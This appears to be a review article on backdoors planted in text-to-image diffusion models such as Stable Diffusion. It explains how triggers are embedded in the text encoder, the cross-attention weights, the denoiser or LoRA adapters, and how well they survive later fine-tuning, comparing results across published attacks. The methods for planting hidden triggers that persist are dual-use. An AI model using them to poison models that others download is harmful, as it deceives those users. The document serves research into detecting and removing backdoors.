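# Backdoors in fine-tuned image generators: whether they persist through later training, and how defences hold up

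## What a backdoor in an image generator is and what it means for one to persist

A backdoor in an image generator is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained or edited into the model and that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger can be a word, a single odd character, a phrase, a meaning, or a pattern in the random noise from which the image starts. Given the trigger, the model produces the backdoor target, which is whatever the attacker wanted, such as one fixed picture, a patch in a corner, a cat where the prompt asked for a dog, or a different artistic style. Otherwise the model behaves normally. The first papers on backdoors in diffusion models, the family of generators that includes Stable Diffusion, appeared at the end of 2022, and researchers have since published many attacks and a growing number of defences. People usually train a model further after its release,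 and a backdoor that worked at first may stop working. It persists if it still works after the further training.

### How a text-to-image diffusion model works

A diffusion model learns to draw by learning to take noise away. During training, a program mixes a real image $x_0$ with random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

As the step number $t$ goes from 1 to $T$, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so the image is almost intact at the first step and almost gone at the last. A neural network called the denoiser takes the mixture and the step number and predicts the noise. Generation runs in reverse, starting from pure noise. At each step, the denoiser predicts the noise and the sampling program removes part of it. Producing an image typically takes some tens of steps.

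Stable Diffusion adds a prompt to this, and Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, describe its parts. An image autoencoder squeezes a picture into a smaller array of numbers, the latent $z$, and expands a finished latent back into a picture; noising and denoising happen on latents because that is cheaper. A text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns them into vectors $c$. This encoder comes ready-made from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. The denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$ is a U-Net, a network that shrinks its input and enlarges it again while passing detail across. Its training minimises the noise-prediction loss

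$$L=\mathbb{E}_{z,c,\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Training minimises the average squared difference between the predicted noise and the real noise across many images, captions, noise samples and steps. Someone who fine-tunes the model on their own pictures usually minimises the same quantity on a much smaller dataset.

The prompt steers the denoiser through its cross-attention layers. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write the operation as

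$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,\qquad K=W_k c,\quad V=W_v c$$

The queries $Q$ come from the half-finished image, the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the prompt vectors, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. For each region of the image, the model compares the region's query with every token's key and adds in the tokens' values in proportion to how well they match. The matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$ hold a small share of the model's weights but control what the image takes from the text. At generation time, the model computes its noise prediction twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and amplifies the difference. This strengthens the effect of everything in the prompt, including any trigger.

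### Why people build on weights they did not train

Most people can't afford to train an image generator from scratch. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) describes how developers instead download a public checkpoint, a file of trained weights, and start their own training from it. Its example is Waifu Diffusion, which a third party fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion. *Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) considers a case in which a service provider unknowingly takes a backdoored checkpoint from an open repository, fine-tunes it on private data and sells access to the resulting model to customers who never see the weights.

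Many users do not retrain the whole model. LoRA, a popular method that needs less compute, freezes the weights and trains a small low-rank addition to them, which people share as a separate file called an adapter. Personalisation methods such as DreamBooth and textual inversion teach a model one new face, object or style from a few pictures.

In all these cases, the model is trained further after the attacker's work and before people use it to make images. The attacker gains little if this training removes the backdoor, and users who rely on fine-tuning to remove it are at risk if it survives. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) points out one important exception. People who build on a ready-made text encoder usually leave it unchanged, so a backdoor in the encoder does not have to survive further training.

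### Two aims and one loss

Chou and colleagues define a successful backdoor by two aims. "High utility" means that the model performs like a clean one when the trigger is absent, and "high specificity" means that it produces the target when the trigger is present. High utility keeps the backdoor hidden, because in their scenario the user checks the downloaded model by eye and with standard quality scores, and accepts it if it does about as well as advertised.

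Attackers who train their backdoor in usually put both aims into one weighted loss. In the form that Zhai and colleagues use for a patch in the image,

$$L=\lambda\,L_{\text{backdoor}}+(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{clean}},\qquad 0\le\lambda\le 1$$

The first term is the noise-prediction loss on triggered prompts paired with images that carry the patch. The second penalises any difference between the model's noise predictions on clean prompts and those of a frozen, untampered copy. Raising $\lambda$ gives the target more weight relative to normal behaviour. Struppek and colleagues use the same two-part structure but compare prompt vectors instead of noise, and Chen and colleagues compare keys and values in cross-attention. Chou and colleagues achieve a similar result by mixing clean and poisoned samples in the training data, with a separate error formula for each.

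The clean term protects image quality and also confines the backdoor to its trigger. Chen and colleagues, whose trigger is a meaning rather than a fixed string, ran their attack on Stable Diffusion v1.5 without that term and found that prompts with only part of the meaning set off the backdoor 77.78% of the time. With the term at the weight they chose, the rate was 3.04%. Zhai and colleagues had the same problem with the ordinary phrase "I love diffusion" as a trigger. At first, a few of its words were enough to make the patch appear, and they had to train on clean examples containing fragments of the phrase before the backdoor responded only to the whole phrase.

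### Where the trigger enters and where the change sits

Some attacks put the trigger in the starting noise. In BadDiffusion (Chou et al.), the attacker adds a pattern such as a pair of eyeglasses to the noise, and a model trained on faces then draws one particular picture of a cat. TrojDiff extended this to a wider range of targets, including a whole category of images, a single image, and images unlike anything in the training data. VillanDiffusion provides a single framework for models with and without prompts, so its triggers can be in the noise or the text. All three store the backdoor in the denoiser's weights.

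The other attacks put the trigger in the prompt, but they differ a good deal in what they alter. Struppek and colleagues changed only the text encoder. When a Latin "o" in the prompt is replaced with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter, their example model draws the singer Rick Astley instead of the requested boats on a lake. The denoiser is clean and correctly draws what the encoder passes to it, but the encoder has substituted a different request. A later attack of this type, IBA, uses a sentence structure as its trigger. In tests by Chen and colleagues, it badly damaged ordinary images, so it largely failed at the first of the two aims.

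BadT2I, Zhai and colleagues' attack, trains the denoiser and leaves the encoder unchanged. The trigger, usually an invisible zero-width space, makes the model add a patch in the upper left corner of the image, replace one object with another or add a style. The object version seems to work on meanings. After training on "dog" and "cat", the model also turned a "puppy" into a kitten, although "puppy" never occurred in the training text.

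*EvilEdit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) needs no training data because it rewrites the model's weights directly, an approach known as model editing. The paper reports that the edit takes less than a second and changes 2.2% of the parameters. It alters the key and value matrices of cross-attention, and in one example it makes the prompt "beautiful dog" produce a zebra. Chen and colleagues alter the same matrices through a short optimisation. Their attack, SemBD, is triggered by a scene, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden, however the user words it. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, prompts that left out the setting still triggered the backdoor 17.8% of the time.

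Attackers can use personalisation to plant a backdoor with very few images. *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes triggers that introduce a new token from those made of tokens already in the model's vocabulary, and finds that new-token triggers are markedly more effective and harder to notice. Textual inversion places the backdoor in a new word vector, while DreamBooth places it in the model's fine-tuned weights. Attackers can also use a LoRA adapter, a route that Chen and colleagues list among those taken by earlier attacks.

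A backdoor's location affects whether it persists, because later training changes only the weights it updates. Training a LoRA adapter for the denoiser leaves a poisoned text encoder unchanged. An edit to $W_k$ and $W_v$ is more likely to be altered, since many fine-tuning methods adjust those matrices, but we can't tell from this alone how much of the backdoor they will remove. A backdoor in an adapter disappears when the user deletes the adapter file, unless someone has already merged the adapter into the base model.

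### What "persist" can mean

Papers on this subject use words like "persistent" and "robust" for at least three properties, and it helps to keep them apart.

- **Retention** is how much of a backdoor still works after ordinary fine-tuning, that is, further training on a user's own data, which does not contain the trigger.
- **Resistance to removal** is how well it holds up when somebody deliberately changes the weights to stop the trigger from working.
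- **Re-emergence** is the return of a backdoor after a removal that seemed to succeed, once the model has undergone more training.

Whether a backdoor seems persistent can depend on when testing stops. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a furniture company downloads a model without knowing that a snowflake symbol in the prompt makes it draw a red door 95% of the time. The company fine-tunes the model on its catalogue, in which no caption has a snowflake, and the symbol still works 90% of the time, so retention is high. An engineer then learns of the trigger and trains the model to treat a prompt with the snowflake exactly like the same prompt without it. The rate falls to 1%, which suggests that the backdoor is easy to remove. The next season, the company fine-tunes the model on a new catalogue, again without snowflakes, and the rate climbs back to 60%. The backdoor would have seemed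 persistent if testing had stopped after the first catalogue, but fragile if it had stopped after the repair, and the earlier rates would not have been enough to predict the last one.

Real experiments need sorting in the same way, because their labels do not always make clear what they test. Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned one backdoored model on ordinary captions and also on captions containing the trigger. Only the first test measures retention, since the second amounts to a removal by someone who already knows the trigger. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored model on clean data and presented this as a test against defences. For the user of a downloaded model, this result also measures retention, because the training data contained no information about the trigger. Testing for re-emergence requires removing the backdoor, training the model further and then measuring the attack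 success rate again, because a measurement taken straight after the removal cannot show whether the backdoor returns.

A retention figure also depends on how long the later training ran and which weights it updated. A backdoor that survives a few hundred steps of training on an adapter may not survive ten thousand steps on the whole denoiser.

### How researchers measure a backdoor, and why the numbers do not travel

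The most common measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs that yield the backdoor target. Zhai and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each type of target to decide whether an image counted as a hit. Struppek and colleagues doubted that a success rate suits image generators at all, because the behaviour of a poisoned one "has a more qualitative character". They instead measured how much more similar the prompt vectors became when the trigger was added to the prompts. Their concern is reasonable, particularly for persistence, because a style that has faded to half its strength may count as a full hit or a complete miss, depending on the classifier's threshold.

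For a target with fixed pixels, mean squared error is a more direct measure. It compares the relevant area of the generated image with the target patch, pixel by pixel. A low error means the backdoor works, so a rising error during later training means it is weakening. The measure does not work for a swapped object or a style, which can look different in every image.

For those targets, researchers often use the CLIP score. CLIP turns an image and a text into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, which is higher when the image fits the text. A working backdoor raises the score against a description of the target. Even a model without a backdoor scores above zero. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, a clean model scored 9.63 on triggered prompts and SemBD scored 28.16. A higher CLIP score also doesn't always mean a higher success rate. In that comparison, BadT2I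 had a slightly higher CLIP score than the text-encoder attack of Struppek and colleagues (24.72 against 23.90) but a far lower success rate (53.6% against 97.56%).

Image quality on clean prompts is usually a matter of the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A program passes two sets of images through Inception, an image-recognition network, summarises each set by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the resulting features, and computes

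$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower score means a closer match. The table shows scores from three papers, which used the same formula but different sets of images. Zhai et al. and Chen et al. both used captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs.

| | Zhai and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Wang and colleagues, *Backdoor Sentinel* |
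|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion version | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Basis of the FID | 10,000 captions | 5,000 captions | distance to a clean reference model's images |
| Clean model, FID | 12.97 | 24.49 | – |
| BadT2I, FID | 12.75 to 13.44 | 24.43 | 39.27 and 41.19 |
| BadT2I, ASR | 60.1% to 98.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| EvilEdit, FID | – | 24.21 | 36.28 |
| EvilEdit, ASR | – | 100% | 46.8% |
| Personalisation, FID | – | 24.43 | 54.80 |
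| Personalisation, ASR | – | 74.5% | 92.9% |

FID scores are hard to compare across papers. Unmodified Stable Diffusion scores 12.97 in one paper, which uses version 1.4, and 24.49 in another, which uses version 1.5. Much of that gap is probably due to sample size, since smaller samples give a higher FID even for the same model, and the change of version may explain some of the rest. The *Backdoor Sentinel* scores measure how far a model's images have moved from those of a clean reference model, so they aren't comparable with the others either. EvilEdit, for example, scores 36 there and 24 in the paper by Chen and colleagues. It is more useful to compare a backdoored model with its starting model within the same paper. By that measure, the BadT2I backdoors barely affect image quality, as Zhai and colleagues found FID changes of only −0.22 to +0.47.

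Success rates are also hard to compare between papers. EvilEdit reaches 100% in one comparison and 46.8% in the other, while BadT2I scores higher in the second than in the first. The papers use different model versions, and very likely different targets, prompts and definitions of success. A success rate measured after fine-tuning therefore means very little without the rate before it. For an EvilEdit model, 45% after fine-tuning would be a large drop from 100% but hardly any change from 46.8%.

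FID also doesn't measure how much individual images change, because it compares whole sets of images. Chen and colleagues also report LPIPS, a learned estimate of how different two images look to a person, measured against the clean model's images, so the clean model scores zero. VillanDiffusion has an FID of 24.48, almost the same as the clean model's 24.49, but its LPIPS of 0.67 is the largest of the seven attacks they compared. Taken together, its images are about as good as the clean model's, but the two models produce quite different images for the same prompt. Someone who checked only FID would not notice if a defence changed a model in the same way.

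## How long triggers survive ordinary fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning did not fully remove the backdoor in any of the tests described below, though it clearly weakened it in some. How fast a trigger fades is much less certain. Few of the tests include both a starting value and a number of training steps, and the researchers used different models, data and measures, so we can't estimate a typical lifetime from these results.

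### A patch after 10,000 steps

In 2023, Zhai and colleagues ran what appears to be the first test of whether a trigger survives ordinary fine-tuning. They trained the denoiser of Stable Diffusion v1.4 for 4,000 steps, after which it placed a small landscape picture in the upper left corner whenever a prompt began with the trigger. They then continued training on images from LAION-Aesthetics, a large web collection filtered for visual appeal, with captions that did not contain the trigger. After 10,000 steps, the mean squared error between the corner of the image and the landscape picture was 0.068. They considered this low and concluded that the backdoor had survived.

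The error of 0.068 is hard to interpret because the paper gives neither the error before the later training nor the error of a clean model. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it means a typical difference of about 0.26, or a quarter of the full range, which is a lot for a faithful copy. Perhaps most images still had a good patch and some had none, or perhaps the patch had faded a little in all of them. The average is consistent with either. A success rate would have helped, but the paper reports one only for a model that had no training after the attack. That rate was 97.8%, with the same landscape patch and 2,000 steps of backdoor training.

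Several conditions of the test favoured the backdoor. The attack had levelled off at about 2,000 steps in the paper's other experiments, so the model in this test had received about twice the training it needed. The later data also came from the same collection used to plant the backdoor, whereas a user's own pictures would normally pull the model towards a new subject or style. The test covered only the patch backdoor. The object and style backdoors were weaker to begin with, at 60.1% to 75.7%, and took 8,000 steps to learn instead of 2,000. This experiment doesn't show whether the model would also forget them at a different speed.

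Zhai and colleagues repeated the run, this time inserting the trigger into each caption with a probability of 0.2 or 0.5. When they put it at random positions, the patch error rose gradually. When they put it at the start of the caption, where it had stood during the attack, the error quickly rose to the level of a clean model and stayed there. This counts as removal rather than ordinary fine-tuning, but it shows that training of this kind could erase the patch. The patch is therefore unlikely to have survived the normal run only because the training was too gentle to change anything.

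The two positions also show how narrowly the model had learned the trigger. A user whose captions happened to contain the trigger in mid-sentence would weaken the backdoor only slowly. A defender who wants to train the backdoor away needs to know both the trigger and where the attacker put it in the prompt.

### A backdoor that held and then dropped

Measuring a backdoor's success rate only at the end of fine-tuning doesn't show how it changed along the way. *Trigger without Trace* (2025), which introduced the sentence-structure attack IBA, reports success rates at successive points during fine-tuning. VillanDiffusion's rate falls slowly at first, from 99.50% to 98.50% and then 96.00%, before dropping to 71.25% at the last checkpoint.

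Anyone who had stopped measuring at 96% would have concluded that fine-tuning hardly affects this backdoor. Even with the last reading, it is unclear whether the rate would level off near 70% or keep falling.

### A trigger defined by meaning

Chen and colleagues used SemBD, an attack whose trigger is a described scene, to plant a backdoor in Stable Diffusion v1.5, where it worked on 100% of triggered prompts. They then fine-tuned the model on a public set of captioned Pokémon pictures, once updating all the weights and once using LoRA. In both cases the success rate stayed above 90% throughout fine-tuning, and the triggered images matched the target description only slightly less well than before.

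The full fine-tuning run is more informative than the LoRA run because it could change the key and value matrices that contain the SemBD backdoor, while LoRA leaves those matrices unchanged.

Chen and colleagues do not give the number of steps or the learning rate in their description of the test, and they do not report how well the model learned to draw Pokémon. If the run was too short or the learning rate too low for the model to learn its new subject, the backdoor would probably have survived too. Zhai and colleagues ruled this out for their patch with a comparison, but Chen and colleagues ran no such comparison.

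The choice of fine-tuning data also matters. Captions for Pokémon pictures will seldom describe anything close to SemBD's cat-and-butterfly trigger. Training on photographs of pets in gardens would teach the model what such scenes really look like, which seems a harder test for this trigger. Chen and colleagues concluded that the backdoor resists standard fine-tuning in general, but one narrow dataset can't support such a broad conclusion.

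The tests also measured only whether the full scene still triggered the backdoor. Before the fine-tuning, some incomplete scenes triggered it too, and later training might have made this more or less common. If a backdoor keeps a high success rate but starts to appear on ordinary prompts, it has survived, but users are much more likely to notice it.

### Many triggers in one model

*Awakening the Hydra* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that carry up to 500 backdoors at once. Each backdoor replaces one object with another when the prompt pairs the original object with a particular rare word, so that a prompt for sunglasses, for example, produces a sandwich. The paper's attack, Hydra, changes both the text encoder and the denoiser.

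Fine-tuning a Hydra model steadily lowered the backdoor's success rate as the number of steps grew. The rate fell less with LoRA than with training on all the weights. The accuracy of images for clean prompts stayed fairly stable, so the backdoor was not fading merely because the model's general ability was declining. The paper presents these results as curves and states no success rates, dataset or number of steps in its text, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size.

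The difference between the two kinds of training is plausible because LoRA does not overwrite the weights that hold the backdoor, but it means that the many users who choose LoRA are less likely to remove a backdoor. Chen and colleagues reported no comparable gap for SemBD, but both of their runs were above 90%, so any gap had to be smaller than 10 percentage points.

### When other attackers train the model next

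A second attacker may also tamper with a backdoored model. Wang and colleagues simulated this by planting six attacks in Stable Diffusion v1.5, one after another. The attacks were Hydra, VillanDiffusion, EvilEdit, the text-encoder attack of Struppek and colleagues, BAGM (which can alter either the encoder or the denoiser) and Nightshade (which poisons the training data for chosen prompts). Each attack was given eight or nine pairs of objects. The results measure retention because the later attackers were not trying to remove the earlier backdoors, although this is not ordinary fine-tuning.

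Hydra's success rate fell as more attacks followed it. When it came last, human raters found the target in 97.9% of triggered images. With two attacks after it, the rate was 93.4%, and with five it was 89.2%. An automatic check based on CLIP gave lower rates of 95.4%, 91.1% and 85.1%, respectively.

Wang and colleagues measure these losses from a starting value of 98.8%. They report the same figure for another model, in which eight attackers all used Hydra to plant a total of 50 pairs, so it was probably not measured on this model before the other attacks began. The 97.9% is a better starting point, and the loss from there after five later attacks is about nine points.

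The human ratings rest on 100 images per model, with one person judging each image. For a true rate $p$ and $n$ images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which comes to about three points at 89.2%. A fall from 97.9% to 89.2% is hard to put down to chance, whereas the fall from 97.9% to 93.4% could be partly luck. They averaged their results over several runs, which narrows the error, and the automatic check supports the same order.

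Some of the loss may have occurred because the model got slightly worse at drawing everything, including the attacker's target, and not because the trigger weakened. Accuracy on clean prompts for the same objects also fell, from 97.6% when Hydra came last to 91.3% when five attacks followed it.

The older attacks generally did badly when they were implanted first. Wang and colleagues report clear drops in success for BAGM, EvilEdit, VillanDiffusion and the text-encoder attack as later attacks accumulated, while Nightshade mainly became less stable on clean prompts. Some of the later attackers in this experiment also altered the text encoder, so the result for the text-encoder attack is consistent with such backdoors surviving when users train only the denoiser.

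The comparison may treat the older attacks unfairly. In the paper's main benchmark, where eight attackers use the same method in turn, VillanDiffusion has a human-rated success rate of 0.0% in every condition. Chen and colleagues measured 90.8% for the same attack, and *Trigger without Trace* reports 99.50% at the start of its series. EvilEdit's results are identical to the last decimal on three datasets, which looks like one measurement entered three times. Methods designed for a single trigger may work poorly with dozens, or Wang and colleagues may not have got the best performance out of them. In either case, the benchmark provides little evidence of how long a single EvilEdit or VillanDiffusion backdoor would last in a model that only its user trains further.

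EvilEdit also shows that a backdoor can fade because the model gets worse at following prompts in general. In the benchmark, EvilEdit's success rate drops from 78.3% with 50 pairs to 25.8% with 500, while accuracy on clean prompts drops from 60.1% to 22.4%.

Wang and colleagues also ran a control in which every later backdoor came from the same method as the first. As the later backdoors were added, the first one's success rate and its accuracy on clean prompts both declined gradually. A backdoor can therefore fade without a clash between different attack methods. But each stage of the control added new backdoors, so it can't show how much of the decline would have happened with clean data.

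### Backdoors carried by adapters

A user who downloads a LoRA adapter can load it next to others or merge it into the base model. In both cases the model computes with

$$W'=W+\sum_i \eta_i B_iA_i$$

where $W$ is a weight matrix of the base model, $B_iA_i$ is the low-rank addition from adapter $i$, and $\eta_i$ is the strength at which the user applies it. Merging saves $W'$ as the new weights, while loading adds the parts together at run time. A backdoor that works with several adapters loaded should therefore also work after a merge at the same strengths.

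*When LoRA Betrays* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested combined adapters using MasqLoRA, an adapter backdoor that, for instance, turns a "cool car" into a cat but leaves a plain "car" alone. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, the object version succeeded 99.8% of the time with one adapter and 91.6% with four. A version hidden in style adapters fell from 81.4% to 65.5%. All the adapters in the stack carried MasqLoRA backdoors, so the test does not show what happens when a user combines one bad adapter with several harmless ones. Here again, the style backdoors weakened as the model deteriorated generally. Its images matched clean prompts less well, with CLIP scores falling from 31.22 to 27.3 for objects and from 30.6 to 23.4 for styles.

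*LoRango* (2026) tests whether a backdoor still works when harmless adapters are loaded alongside it. Its attack splits the backdoor between two adapters. Each seems normal when loaded alone, and loading both triggers the backdoor. The tests used SDXL, a larger successor to the early Stable Diffusion models, and four kinds of target: a changed subject, style, material or scene structure. Success rates ranged from 98% to 100% with only the pair loaded, and from 87% to 99% with four unrelated adapters added. The style backdoor's success rate fell the most.

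The same experiments also measured how far the images moved towards the target, and here the results were less regular. For the style backdoor, the shift fell to 69% of its original value with four extra adapters. For the scene-structure backdoor, it rose to 135% with one extra adapter and returned to about 99% with four. Extra adapters evidently alter a backdoor's effect but don't consistently weaken it.

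Another test moved the adapters unchanged from SDXL to RealVisXL, a compatible checkpoint. This changed the base model but not the weights that carry the backdoor, which is almost the reverse of a fine-tuning test. Success rates stayed between 95% and 100%, but the movement towards the target fell by almost half for two backdoors, from 0.037 to 0.019 for style and from 0.025 to 0.014 for scene structure. The success rates barely reflected this drop, which supports the doubts of Struppek and colleagues about that measure.

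Lyu and colleagues did not train a model further after adding their adapters, and the main experiments in *LoRango* do not include such training either. Merging an adapter makes its backdoor part of the model's ordinary weights, so further training can change it like any other backdoor. It is still unknown whether it would fade faster because it began as a small low-rank addition.

### How far the evidence reaches

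The people who designed each backdoor also tested it, except for VillanDiffusion and the older attacks in the Hydra comparison. The designers had an interest in showing that their backdoors last. The exceptions were tested by people who had designed competing attacks and had the opposite interest. These interests do not make the measurements wrong, but the testers also chose the data, the length of the run and the learning rate.

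Of the three teams that fine-tuned their own backdoored models, only Zhai and colleagues state how long they trained. They ran 10,000 steps, two and a half times as many as they had used to plant the patch. That is a reasonable test for a hobbyist's fine-tune, but a company building a product on a downloaded model could train for far longer. The late drop in VillanDiffusion is a reason not to assume that the backdoor would stay as strong over a longer run.

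The fine-tuning results also come almost entirely from early models. Zhai and colleagues used Stable Diffusion v1.4, Chen and colleagues used v1.5, and Wang and colleagues ran most of their experiments on v1.5. Attacks on newer models work at first. Hydra reached human-rated success rates of 96.6% on SDXL and 94.7% on Stable Diffusion 3.5, and SemBD averaged 99.82% on SDXL over six random seeds. In small trials of 20 images each, the paired adapters in *LoRango* worked 95% of the time on Stable Diffusion 3 and 80% of the time on FLUX. All of these rates were measured without any later training. Stable Diffusion 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX use transformers as denoisers instead of a U-Net, so the fine-tuning results for a U-Net may not carry over to them.

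The tests above also cover the attacks unevenly. The only evidence here on EvilEdit and the text-encoder attack comes from the flawed Hydra comparison. The tests provide no figures for personalisation backdoors or for triggers in the starting noise.

Even so, the results consistently show that fine-tuning on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor, so users shouldn't assume a downloaded model is safe just because they have trained it further. The table lists the measured cases. Percentages are success rates, and a dash means that the paper gives no figure.

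| Backdoor | Model | Where it sits | Later training or change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, patch | Stable Diffusion v1.4 | denoiser | 10,000 steps on LAION-Aesthetics | – | patch error 0.068 |
| VillanDiffusion | Stable Diffusion | denoiser | fine-tuning, several checkpoints | 99.50% at the first | 71.25% at the last |
| SemBD | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | cross-attention keys and values | Pokémon pictures, all weights or LoRA | 100% | above 90% |
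| Hydra | not stated | text encoder and denoiser | fine-tuning, all weights or LoRA | – | gradual fall, smaller with LoRA |
| Hydra | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | text encoder and denoiser | two other attacks | 98.8% | 93.4% |
| Hydra | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | text encoder and denoiser | five other attacks | 98.8% | 89.2% |
| First of several same-method backdoors | not stated | depends on the method | more backdoors of the same kind | – | gradual fall |
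| MasqLoRA, object | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | adapter | three more MasqLoRA adapters | 99.8% | 91.6% |
| MasqLoRA, style | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | adapter | three more MasqLoRA adapters | 81.4% | 65.5% |
| LoRango, four targets | SDXL | two adapters | four unrelated adapters | 98% to 100% | 87% to 99% |
| LoRango, four targets | SDXL | two adapters | move to RealVisXL | 98% to 100% | 95% to 100% |

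## Why triggers survive, and triggers trained to survive

A backdoor can outlast fine-tuning because training on clean data doesn't train the model to respond differently to the trigger. This explanation fits most results so far, but it accounts for slow fading better than permanent survival. Much also depends on where in the model the attacker stored the backdoor. Some researchers have deliberately built triggers to last, for protective purposes such as proving who owns a model. Those triggers have survived fine-tuning that removed a simpler one.

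### The basic explanation

The argument has three premises:

1. Ordinary training data lacks the trigger, so the loss never penalises the triggered behaviour. If no caption in the furniture company's catalogue has a snowflake, drawing a red door in response to one costs nothing during training.
2. Training changes the weights mainly in directions that clean prompts use, because only those directions affect the loss.
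3. The response to the trigger therefore changes only as far as it shares those directions.

The argument is easiest to check for a single linear projection, such as the key or value matrix in cross-attention, which turns a token vector $c$ into $Wc$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to that output and $\eta$ the learning rate. One step of plain gradient descent on $c$ changes the matrix by

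$$\Delta W=-\eta\,g\,c^{T}$$

and so changes the output for a trigger vector $t$ by

$$\Delta W\,t=-\eta\,g\,(c\cdot t)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $c$ and $t$ both have length 1 and that the step moves the output for $c$ by 1 unit. The output for $t$ then moves by 0.1 if the cosine between the two vectors is 0.1, and not at all if they are at right angles. If the user's captions contain the trigger itself, $t$ takes the place of $c$ and its output moves by the full unit. This fits the BadT2I patch, which survived training on captions without the trigger but vanished quickly when the captions began with it.

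Small overlaps between a trigger and many clean vectors can add up. Suppose 25 clean vectors are at right angles to one another, each has a cosine of 0.1 with the trigger, and training moves the output for each by 1 unit. If all these outputs move in the same direction, the trigger's output moves by 25 × 0.1 = 2.5 units, further than any of the clean ones. If they move in unrelated directions, the effects largely cancel, and the trigger's output moves by only about √25 × 0.1 = 0.5 units. Teaching a model one uniform style might therefore weaken a backdoor faster than training it on varied pictures, though none of the fine-tuning tests above compared the two.

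The same reasoning may explain the late drop in VillanDiffusion's success rate. A classifier counts an image as a hit until the model's response to the trigger has drifted far enough to change what the image depicts, so the response could drift for a long time before the success rate falls.

### Where the explanation falls short

The denoiser rarely receives a trigger as a separate vector. The text encoder mixes information between tokens, so a trigger early in the prompt also changes the vectors for later words, such as "dog". The changed vector for "dog" is probably still close to the one produced without the trigger, so training on clean pictures of dogs could change what the model generates from both.

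Lu, Tang and colleagues give some evidence of this mixing in *Beyond the False Trade-off* (2026). They planted backdoors in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion v1.5 and counted an attack as successful when the encoder's output was close enough to the target's. A trigger made of lookalike characters worked on about 98% of typical image prompts but only about 61% of news texts. For a trigger that changed the sentence structure, the success rate fell from about 98% to 73%, while a fixed opening phrase worked on about 98% of both. The encoder's response to the first two triggers evidently depended on the surrounding words.

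Much of the denoiser processes the partly denoised image, and the layers that draw the attacker's patch or cat also draw everything else. Every fine-tuning image changes these layers, so the trigger may still produce the same signal in cross-attention while later layers no longer turn it into the same picture.

The formula above also assumes plain gradient descent. Most people fine-tune with an optimiser such as Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately, so the cosine no longer gives the exact shift. Many also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, including those that no clean prompt uses. Even a trigger at right angles to all the clean data can therefore drift.

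These objections explain why full fine-tuning gradually weakens some backdoors, as it did with Hydra. When the trigger is absent from the data, training puts no direct pressure on the backdoor, and the remaining indirect pressure depends on the overlap. We can't infer the size of that overlap just from knowing that the trigger is a rare word.

### How storage affects survival

A backdoor in the text encoder may weaken even if the user trains only the denoiser. The encoder still turns a triggered prompt into the same vectors, but the denoiser may have learned to generate a different image from those vectors. Some users also train the encoder, for example with some versions of DreamBooth that train it along with the denoiser.

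If the attacker edited a cross-attention matrix $W$ and the user's LoRA adapter adds to the same matrix, the model computes

$$(W+BA)\,t=Wt+BAt$$

The term $BAt$ can weaken the backdoor while the adapter is loaded, but removing the adapter restores the original backdoor in full. Full fine-tuning changes $W$ itself, so the user has no separate part to remove.

An adapter's rank limits how many independent directions of its input it can respond to, so a lower-rank adapter should have fewer ways to disturb a trigger. An experiment in *SleeperMark* by Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind EvilEdit, supports this. They used WatermarkDM, an earlier watermark that makes Stable Diffusion v1.4 draw one particular picture in response to a trigger prompt, and then trained LoRA adapters on about 1,200 pictures in the style of the manga series *Naruto*. Before the LoRA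 training, an automatic check recognised the watermark picture in 88.3% of the generated images. After 200 steps, the rate was 74.2% at rank 20, 68.4% at rank 80, 48.3% at rank 320 and 13.8% at rank 640.

By 2,000 steps it was zero at every rank, so a low rank only delayed the loss. All the adapters used the same learning rate, and the larger ones may simply have learned the new style faster. Still, ordinary fine-tuning clearly disabled a trigger that never appeared in the training data, even with LoRA, which is often the gentler method.

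### Do triggers and clean prompts need the same weights?

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) offers another way to study the overlap. Researchers developed it to stop neural networks from forgetting old tasks while learning new ones. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{EWC}}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ is the original value of weight $i$, $\theta_i$ is its current value, and $F_i$ estimates how much the old task depends on that weight. Lu and colleagues applied the penalty while planting backdoors, with clean prompts as the old task. If a backdoor needs the weights that matter most for clean prompts, the penalty should make it hard to plant.

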